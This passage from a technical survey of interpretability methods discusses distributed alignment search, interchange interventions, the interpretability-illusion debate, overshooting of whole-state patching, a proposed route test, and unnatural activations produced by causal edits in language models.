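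That figure applies only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but a swap along the rescaled vector $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives the full output of 5. The check still can't identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Because the output is a single number, every direction that affects it has the same connected part, up to sign and length, so the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes with rescaling. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share that the correct direction keeps. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 entries and different directions can have different connected parts.

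Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that a network's states on natural inputs usually vary partly within the null space of later computation. A direction that describes this variation well will therefore often have a disconnected part, which they see as no reason to reject it. They also show that, after a rotation of the hidden state, the small network computes $x - x + x$. The two positive terms are copies of the input, one of which the negative term normally cancels, and swapping either copy gives the source's output. They consider both valid descriptions of how the network copies its input.

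Makelov and colleagues had made a similar point about their own example. They rotate the hidden state to the perpendicular directions

$$\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \frac{(-1, 1, -2)}{\sqrt{6}}, \qquad \frac{(-1, 1, 1)}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

In these coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction carries the input to the output. The second direction is disconnected, because it varies but has an output weight of zero. The third is dormant, because it has a nonzero output weight but is always 0. The original third unit is a mixture of only these last two, so it now looks like the illusory one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates.

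Makelov and colleagues respond that a real transformer has natural boundaries between its components. To exchange the roles in GPT-2, a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden activation with the residual stream. They argue that this mixture would make a poorer explanation because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. They acknowledge that their claim of an illusion in GPT-2 therefore depends on treating these components as meaningful units.

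#### Training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues also argue that the examples result from how the team trained and scored the directions. GPT-2 solves about 92% of the name sentences, but the MLP direction has an IIA of only 4.2%. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, if a swap reduces the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, and "John" has the remaining probability in both cases, the logit difference falls by about half.

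The example is correct, but GPT-2 starts much further from even odds. A 46.7% reduction in a logit difference of 3.3 would make "Mary" about 6 times as likely as "John" instead of 27 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads normally carry the signal and changing one may not change the answer.

The experiments in Wu and colleagues' reply partly support Makelov and colleagues on this point. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got almost the same result, an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They then trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately and got an IIA of 0% every time, even though the heads' combined output reached 48%. A low IIA for one component therefore doesn't show that the component plays no part. But Wu and colleagues are right that someone comparing the two places by IIA would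 have chosen the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

Their objection to the fact experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can overfit, and it tests only the hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. In the conference version of the paper, of which Geiger is also an author, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the name-order result, because the test sentences used new names and wording. The objection also doesn't undermine the warning about fact editing, since ROME too fits each edit to a single fact.

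### What counts as the network's own pathway

The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether a successful swap must work through a pathway that the network uses on natural inputs. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction, if its effect is real, as a discovery about hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to explain what the model does without intervention. For that purpose, the −8% from swapping the full MLP activation is more relevant, because it shows what the MLP transmits when its activation comes from a real input.

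Two strong signals that cancel could still produce that number. Researchers have found heads in other circuits that partly counteract one another. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out cancellation here, but they consider it unlikely because it would have to be nearly perfect, which would be a coincidence, and because the random copy of the MLP produced a similar direction without having learned anything. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task, since most components seem to play no significant role in the circuits researchers have traced.

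One response is to choose directions by something other than their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible before swapping their contents. This method should be unlikely to pick out a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, because the remaining subspace would still contain information closely related to what the mixture contains.

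Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept in *Parasite Features* that a direction may have a part in the null space, but they still reject some successful swaps. They object when a swap joins two directions that have no causal connection in the network, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output, even if the second is not dormant. In the language model Pythia-1b, they trained an intervention that used the gender of a sentence's subject to make the following verb singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model handles both kinds of agreement correctly, so it is very unlikely to have learned this connection itself.

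They found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, in sums such as 27 + 64. The intervention copied whether the units digits produce a carry, so copying from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. It worked well at layer 20, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the one that changed the tens digit. Deleting both directions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That is strong evidence that the model doesn't need them, though other parts of the network may have compensated. Both interventions used a linear map slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS, and ordinary rotations worked less well. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same kind of false success, but only under stricter conditions.

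## Sentiment and grammar tasks

In GPT-2, swapping along one learned direction changed the output more than copying the whole activation did. Published results on sentiment and grammar show the same pattern. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a sentiment direction that scores 109.8% on a scale where whole-state patching scores 100%. In *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammar tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the excess comes mostly from the objective that DAS optimises, so it may not show that DAS isolates the concept more cleanly than the full activation does.

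### A direction for sentiment

The sentiment experiment uses short reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should complete with a word like "great". If "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed", it should choose a word like "terrible". Tigges and colleagues fitted directions to the activations at the adjective, then tested them on reviews with new adjectives and on sentences from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

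The table gives percentages for Pythia-1.4b at the best layer for each method. "Transferred" is the share of the logit difference between the two reviews that the swap carries over, and "flipped" is how often the swap reverses the model's preferred answer.

| Direction | Template, transferred | Template, flipped | Treebank, transferred | Treebank, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
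| Mean difference | 73.9 | 81.8 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 71.1 | 86.4 | 30.8 | 16.8 |
| First principal component | 62.7 | 72.7 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A mean difference is the average activation for positive reviews minus the average for negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, it is almost parallel to the probe direction (cosine similarity 0.99), and the DAS direction is fairly close to both (0.87). Deleting this direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the Treebank, which is also evidence that models use it.

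The 109.8% figure is shaky because it is the best result from 24 layers, on a few dozen prompts at most. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code on seven models and got scores from 79.0% to 198.8%. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true score may not exceed 100%. Only Pythia-410m, at 198.8%, might clearly exceed 100%, depending on whether one corrects for the small sample.

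### Ranking methods on grammar

CausalGym gives much stronger evidence of the excess. Its 29 tasks consist of pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Arora and colleagues used each of seven methods to fit one direction for every layer and every region of the sentence. They fitted each direction on 400 examples and swapped along it in 100 others. They measured the average change in the log odds of the source's answer against the base's, then scored each method by taking the best region in each layer and averaging over layers.

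DAS is the only one of the seven methods with access to the model's outputs, so it might succeed by learning the task itself. To check this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words. For example, a swap from "he" to "she" had to produce "give" instead of "dog". They define a method's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. The table shows the averages for Pythia-1b.

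| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A score of 3.66 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 39, and 10.74 to multiplying them by about 46,000. DAS scores by far the highest, but the probe is more selective. The probe's selectivity can exceed its score because its swaps sometimes move the arbitrary answers the wrong way. Linear discriminant analysis uses the labels but does hardly better than chance. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which inflates components with low variance, so it probably fails for the same reason as the unregularised birth-year probe.

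The benchmark also scores whole-state patching in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by the whole-state patching score and found that DAS's median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of nine model sizes. The other methods scored higher than whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

They also found that the released code mistakenly mixes up the token positions of the base and the source. This affects the 19 of 29 tasks where the two sentences can differ in length in tokens. In five small Pythia models, correcting the mistake raised the mean difference's score on these tasks from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS, retrained with the corrected code, still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The probe and the mean difference are therefore better than the published ranking suggests, and they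 nearly match the whole-state effect without exceeding it.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

The sum rule for perpendicular directions implies that one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number. In that case, copying the remaining parts as well pushes the output back.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, a unit vector at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$ is $d = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. A swap along it has the effect

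$$(d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta) = (\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)\cos\varphi .$$

| Angle | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | the difference between the inputs | 1 |
| 22.5° | halfway between the difference and the gradient | 1.207 |
| 45° | the gradient | 1 |
| 90° | perpendicular to the difference | 0 |
| 112.5° | perpendicular to the halfway direction | −0.207 |

Swapping along the difference $\Delta$ or along the gradient has an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state, while swapping along any direction between them has a larger effect. The halfway direction is close enough to $\Delta$ that the swap captures most of the difference between the inputs, and it turns some of that difference into a shift along the second coordinate. Copying the rest of the state as well would undo that shift.

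For a set of input pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the differences and gradients in a symmetric matrix,

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^{\top} + \Delta w^{\top}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The average first-order effect of a swap along $d$ is $d^{\top} M d$. A symmetric matrix with $D$ rows has $D$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and a swap along an eigenvector has an effect equal to its eigenvalue. The effect along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A single direction can therefore have any effect between the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_D$, and the largest, $\lambda_1$, and nothing outside that range. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the effect of whole-state patching. In the example,

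$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207, which add up to 1.

For a single pair, the largest eigenvalue is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert)$. This is greater than the whole-state effect, $w \cdot \Delta$, unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. With several pairs, even the best direction can have a smaller average effect than whole-state patching. For example, if one pair differs only along the first coordinate and another only along the second, and the output for each pair depends only on the coordinate where that pair differs, the best average effect is half that of whole-state patching, because no single direction can carry both differences in full.

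The network and the inputs fix the range, and the training objective determines where in the range a learned direction ends up. Ordinary DAS uses a cross-entropy loss, which rewards overshooting and so pulls the direction towards the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. Using the squared gap between the swap's effect and the total effect $T$ as the loss instead penalizes overshooting.

### When a mean difference matches the whole state

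Suppose the activations of every pair differ along the same line, by varying amounts and in either direction. If each class of input also has its own answer, the mean difference between the classes lies on that line. A swap along it copies the entire difference between base and source, so it has the same effect as whole-state patching. A heavily penalised probe finds the same line because its weights become proportional to the activations' covariances with the label.

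Real pairs meet this condition only approximately. For instance, some CausalGym pairs compare "senators" with "minister", which differ in more than grammatical number. For sentiment, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a single direction misses part of the representation, because the way a text uses sentiment may change how models encode it.

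If all pairs also share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the mean difference:

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 45° this ratio is 1.21, as in the example. It rises to 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°, so an objective that rewards a large effect can overshoot much further when later computation uses little of the difference between the inputs.

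### Overshooting just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks and fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts such as a city's language, and the name sentences from the GPT-2 experiments. They began with the activation at the last position after the last layer, where patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect. They trained DAS with different losses from the same starting directions and measured the results on test pairs.

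With cross-entropy, the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where the search had found a direction that could exceed it. With squared error and $T$ as the target, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. Concept DAS, whose target is the model's normal output on the source, had median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$. Because only the loss changed, these results are strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess over $T$.

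The angle formula also worked well. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the whole-state effect. Calculated from the training pairs alone, the angle predicted the largest effect of any single direction to within a median of 2.1 to 5.6% in each model. (This excludes Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits with a nonlinear function that makes the first-order formulas less accurate.)

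Nearly all the cases where DAS failed to overshoot involve sentences whose base answer is "ever", to which the models gave a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further would still increase the log odds, but it would hardly raise the probability of the source's answer, so it would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss. On sentences with twenty different names, no single direction could reach $T$ in any model, as in the case where one direction cannot work for every pair. When DAS could swap 16 or more directions at once, it overshot on these sentences too.

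One alternative explanation is that the pairs also differ in a second feature that works against the target concept. Whole-state patching would copy both features, while DAS could leave out the second. The team therefore rebuilt the six number-agreement tasks so that only the subject's number changed, as in "senator" and "senators". DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task.

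Testing on new examples doesn't reliably reveal the problem either, because the overshoot can be the same for every example. On two-name sentences, DAS exceeded $T$ on unseen templates in all 13 models tested. The excess often disappeared when the test material differed more from the training material. For example, directions trained on the film template had a median effect of 0.83 times $T$ on other sentiment templates.

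### A film review inside the network

In the six smallest models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured the effect of whole-state patching at each place in the network, meaning one region of the sentence at one layer. Ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input reaches. The median excess at these places was 0.14 times $T$.

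One example pairs the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a version that contains "vile" and "hated". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the verb's whole activation at layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 times $T$. Swapping along the direction that DAS had learned at the same place moved it by 0.86 times $T$.

Most of this difference depends on attention. An attention head at the last word scores every earlier position and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much information it takes from each position. Let $a$ be the gradient of the verb's score with respect to the verb's activation. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while a swap along $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If the score doesn't depend on the difference between the two verbs, $a \cdot \Delta$ is zero and whole-state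 patching leaves the weight unchanged. A swap along a direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ can still raise the score by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$. If $\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$ is 10 and the verb's weight is initially 0.01, the score rises by 5 and the weight rises to 0.60, so the head moves much more information from the verb to the last word than it normally would.

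To measure this contribution, the team repeated the swap while keeping all later attention weights at their values from the base run. DAS's effect at the verb fell from 0.86 to 0.09 times $T$, about the same as whole-state patching. The learned swap's effects were also uneven. In one training run, it raised the last word's attention to the verb when the source review was negative, but when the source was positive, it lowered that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 times $T$. If the direction simply carried the sentiment, we would expect swaps to work about equally well both ways.

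Across all the places in the six models, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching itself. Freezing attention typically removed 57 to 72% of DAS's effect in sentences that depend on a negation or a question word, and 16 to 26% in number and gender agreement. At the last position after the last layer, it removed none of the effect, because no attention is computed after that point.

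DAS trained with a squared error aimed at $T$ still overshot the whole-state effect at most places, because a single place usually transmits only part of $T$. When the team instead aimed the same loss at the effect of whole-state patching at each place, DAS ended up close to that effect. An untrained direction can also overshoot. Outside the name tasks, swaps along the mean difference had 0.88 times the total whole-state effect, and swaps along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swaps along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, as the geometry of the two-dimensional example would suggest.

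### The route test

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a test of whether a learned effect matches what the network itself transmits through a place. It works for a direction from any method:

1. Measure the effect $e$ of a swap along the direction on test pairs.
2. On the training pairs, measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Then patch the place together with each other region of the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that region alone. Keep the setting in which the place adds the most.
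3. Measure whole-state patching in that setting on the test pairs. This gives the reference effect, $G^*$.
4. Repeat the swap along the direction with all later attention weights fixed at their base values.
5. Calculate 95% intervals for $e$, $G^*$, their difference and their ratio by resampling the test pairs.
6. If the interval for $G^*$ lies above zero, the place is on the network's route, and a ratio $e/G^*$ reliably above 1 indicates an excess. If $G^*$ is not reliably above zero but both $e$ and $e - G^*$ are, the effect is off-route: the direction changes the output at a place where whole-state patching has no detectable positive effect. In any other case, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the place.

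The second step matters when two parts of a sentence work together, as in a logical "and", so that patching either part alone has no effect. The route test would credit a place with the change it adds once the other part is patched.

The table shows the test's results for DAS directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Effects are multiples of $T$, and the last column shows how much of $e$ disappears when attention is frozen. The final row uses a different template, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

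| Place | $e$ | $G^*$ | Result | Lost with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | below reference | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | matches reference | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 times reference | 89% |
| Last position, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 times reference | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | off-route | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | off-route | 12% |

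DAS was off-route at 4,300 of the 18,221 places. Most of the effects at these places were small, with a median of 0.04$T$, and nine in ten were below 0.43$T$.

The test can also confirm part of a published result while casting doubt on another part. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b decides between "any" and "some" after sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". They concluded that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this path with whole-state patching. However, at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS had effects of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$, while whole-state patching had effects of at most 0.06. Someone reading only the DAS results might conclude that the model still relied on "No" in those layers.

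IIA cannot show such an excess once whole-state patching produces the source's answer for every pair.

### Cancelling signals

Whole-state patching measures only the net effect of all the activation's components at a given place in the network. Suppose one component moves the answer $0.5T$ towards the source's answer and another moves it $0.4T$ back. Patching the whole state then moves the answer by $0.1T$, while patching along a direction that isolates the first component moves it by $0.5T$. The route test would show a fivefold excess, even though the network produces both signals on natural inputs.

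Tanyel and Ayvaz answer that only the net effect reaches the output. This makes whole-state patching a suitable reference for how much a location contributes to the answer, but it doesn't show whether later layers read a signal for the concept there.

As with the MLP in GPT-2, cancellation would have to be almost perfect to explain most of the off-route effects. At those places, the upper limit of the interval for $G^*$ had a median of 0.001 times $T$. Cancellation is harder to rule out where whole-state patching has a small positive effect, because there it would only need to be partial. Freezing attention doesn't resolve the question, because a network's normal signals can also work through attention, as the name-order signal does in GPT-2.

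The reference also copies only the last token of a region and combines a place with at most one other region, so it can miss information that the network spreads more widely. The team tested only base models, not models trained further to be assistants, and most of the measurements inside networks come from models with at most a billion parameters. The first-order theory is less reliable inside networks, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The route test doesn't depend on the theory because it compares measured effects.

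A ratio of 1 does not prove that a direction is right, as the three-unit network showed. The test also assumes that a successful swap should produce the source's answer, so it does not suit hypotheses that can predict a different answer, such as the one about the equality network.

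## States the network never produces

In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues constructed, a swap produces the source's output by putting the network in a state that no input can create. Grant, Han and colleagues report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that such off-distribution states are common in practice. Some are harmless because whatever is unnatural about them doesn't affect later layers. Others activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, so the output can change as predicted for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

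### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose activations have two entries, and the natural activations for some class of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Let the base be $(0, r)$ and the source $(r, 0)$, both on the edge of the disc. Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives $(r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin, so it lies outside the disc even though each of its entries comes from a natural activation.

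Grant and colleagues prove that if the experimenter may copy any set of entries from one state into another, the results are all natural only when every combination of individually possible values occurs naturally. Among convex sets of natural states, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. By the same reasoning, swaps along a single direction $v$ always produce natural states only if every natural reading along $v$ occurs with every natural remainder.

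In a film review, the activation at the word "incredible" has a positive reading along the sentiment direction, and the rest of the activation identifies the word. A swap can give it the reading of "horrible" while leaving the rest unchanged, but reviews seldom contain an "incredible" that is as negative as "horrible". Swaps are informative because they separate properties that usually occur together, so they often can't avoid producing activations that differ somewhat from natural ones.

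### Measuring the departure

Grant and colleagues measured how far the activations created by three methods depart from those a language model produces on its own, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, by repeating an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts. They also compared a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions with 2,000 of the model's own activations, and tested Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many directions to swap, on 1,000 swapped activations.

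Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of points as piles of earth and finds the least average distance over which one would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. For $N$ natural activations $h_i$ and $N$ edited activations $\hat{h}_i$, it is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)} \rVert ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing each natural activation with a different edited one. Grant and colleagues used a fast approximation.

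For example, suppose the natural activations are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping their first entries gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each edited point is 2 away from both natural points, so the earth mover's distance between the two sets is 2. But the distance is 0 on either entry alone, because both sets contain the values −1 and 1 in that entry. Measuring only along the swapped direction would therefore miss the difference.

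Two samples of natural activations also differ from each other, so Grant and colleagues took as their baseline the distance between the original natural activations and the natural activations that the edits should have reproduced. All three methods exceeded this baseline, but Grant and colleagues stress that this does not show that a method is invalid or its conclusions wrong.

### Price comparisons in Alpaca

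The Boundless DAS measurement comes from an experiment in which the swaps worked well. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. In each prompt, they gave Alpaca a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, such as 3.50 dollars, and told it to answer "yes" if the amount fell within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

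Boundless DAS learns where the block of swapped coordinates begins and ends. During training, the edges of the block are soft, and coordinate $i$ of the rotated activation becomes a blend of $1 - m_i$ parts of the base's reading and $m_i$ parts of the source's, with

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

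Gradient descent adjusts the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ together with the rotation, while $\beta$ gradually shrinks. A coordinate ten places inside one boundary and far from the other takes 73% of its value from the source when $\beta = 10$ and over 99.99% when $\beta = 1$. For the final test, the method rounds every $m_i$ to 0 or 1, which makes the edit an ordinary swap.

One hypothesis was that Alpaca first computes whether the amount is above the lower bound. Suppose the base prompt has an amount of 3 dollars and bounds of 4 and 8, and the source prompt has an amount of 7 dollars and bounds of 2 and 6. The answer to both is no. But the source's amount is above its lower bound, so swapping this result into the base should change the answer to yes, because 3 dollars is below the base's upper bound.

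Wu and colleagues tested this and three other hypotheses. The table gives the highest IIA across the layers and token positions they tried, from the best of three training runs, along with the approximate score of a random rotation.

| What the swap should replace | IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The judgements about both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
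| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The results support the first two hypotheses far more than the others. The lower-bound judgement also transferred to new bounds. Its IIA was 0.94 with the training bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, and 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The directions for both judgements still scored 0.83 when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In a randomly initialised network of the same design, Boundless DAS reached up to 0.69, but its score fell to zero on all these transfer tests.

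The best IIA for the lower bound is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than the one it reached by itself. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. Copying so many readings at once can create an unnatural combination in many ways. Grant and colleagues measured this setting and found that a swap can have a high IIA and still leave the network in states that differ from its natural ones.

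### Harmless and harmful departures

Let $f$ be the function the network computes from the edited layer onwards. A departure $d$ has no effect on the output if $f(h + d) = f(h)$ for every natural activation $h$. Grant and colleagues call the set of all such departures the behavioural null space, and consider these departures harmless to most claims about what $f$ does. The simplest example is a departure that the next weight matrix maps to zero.

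An unnatural combination can also be harmless when later layers use only coarse information. Suppose an activation has readings $a$ and $b$, and later layers use only the sign of $b$. If the natural pairs are (10, 2) and (1, 1), swapping $b$ from the second into the first gives (10, 1), which never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because $b$ is still positive. The unnatural combination doesn't undermine the claim that $b$ influences the output through its sign.

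Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether a departure from the network's natural states is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A departure that doesn't change the combined output of several layers may still change calculations inside them, which matters for a claim about those calculations. An edit may also activate a hidden pathway, which is any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects the output after an edit. Hidden pathways are less of a concern for someone who only wants to know whether a direction can control the output than for someone who wants to know how the network normally produces it.

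### A class that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues show how this happens in a small circuit with four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The circuit adds the three units to get a score, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The edit adds the difference between these averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations.

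| | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits flip the class to A. In case 1, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is zero on every natural input. An experimenter who looks only at the class would count this edit as a success, although the circuit never uses that unit to recognise class A.

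To check this, Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A, which here is the line segment between the class's two natural activations. The nearest point on that segment is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that point, the third unit is inactive again and the score is zero, so the flip disappears. They conclude that the departure from natural activations caused the flip.

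The second case makes this check less conclusive. Its edited activation is just as absent from natural inputs, yet it produces exactly the hidden values (0.25, 0, 0) of a natural A input, so nothing is unusual from the hidden layer onwards. Projection still removes the flip, because it moves the activation to the same point as before, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This is the average of the two A activations, and the circuit doesn't assign it to class A. Losing an effect after projection therefore doesn't prove that the effect came through a hidden pathway. The values of the hidden units do distinguish the two cases.

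### Effects that depend on the context

An edit can also have side effects that remain invisible in the tested context. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context value $c$ and a third class, C. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B:

$$\text{A: } u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad \text{B: } 0.25, \qquad \text{C: } u_3 + c - 1 .$$

After the case 1 edit, $u_3$ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c - 0.5$. The output is A, as the experimenter intended, when $c$ is below 0.75, and C when $c$ is above 0.75. On natural inputs, $u_3$ is zero and the output can be C only if $c$ exceeds 1.25. For context values between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore makes the network output C, which is the answer for neither the base nor the source.

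Grant and colleagues call such effects dormant behavioural changes. Finding them all would require testing every possible context, which isn't feasible. Testing an edit in a wider range of contexts makes catching one more likely, as does recording changes in all the outputs instead of only the two expected answers.

### A natural reading in an unnatural combination

Emneby and colleagues defend the swaps in their birth-year experiment by arguing that a swap copies a value the network really produced. The ReLU circuit shows that this helps in some cases. Let $\delta$ be the mean difference (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both natural A activations have $\delta \cdot h = 0.5$, but the edit in case 1 raises $\delta \cdot h$ from 0 to 0.75, beyond any natural value. A swap along $\delta$ raises it only to 0.5, which gives the activation (0.33, 0.33, 1, −0.33). The third unit stays inactive, and the class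 remains B.

In case 2, the swap gives (0.67, 0.67, 1, 0.33) and a score of 0.5, which changes the class to A. The third unit is again inactive, but the first two are now active together, with values of 0.33 and 0.17. No natural input activates both, so the state of the hidden layer is unnatural even though the reading along the swapped direction is natural.

Grant and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the output is

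$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4 ,$$

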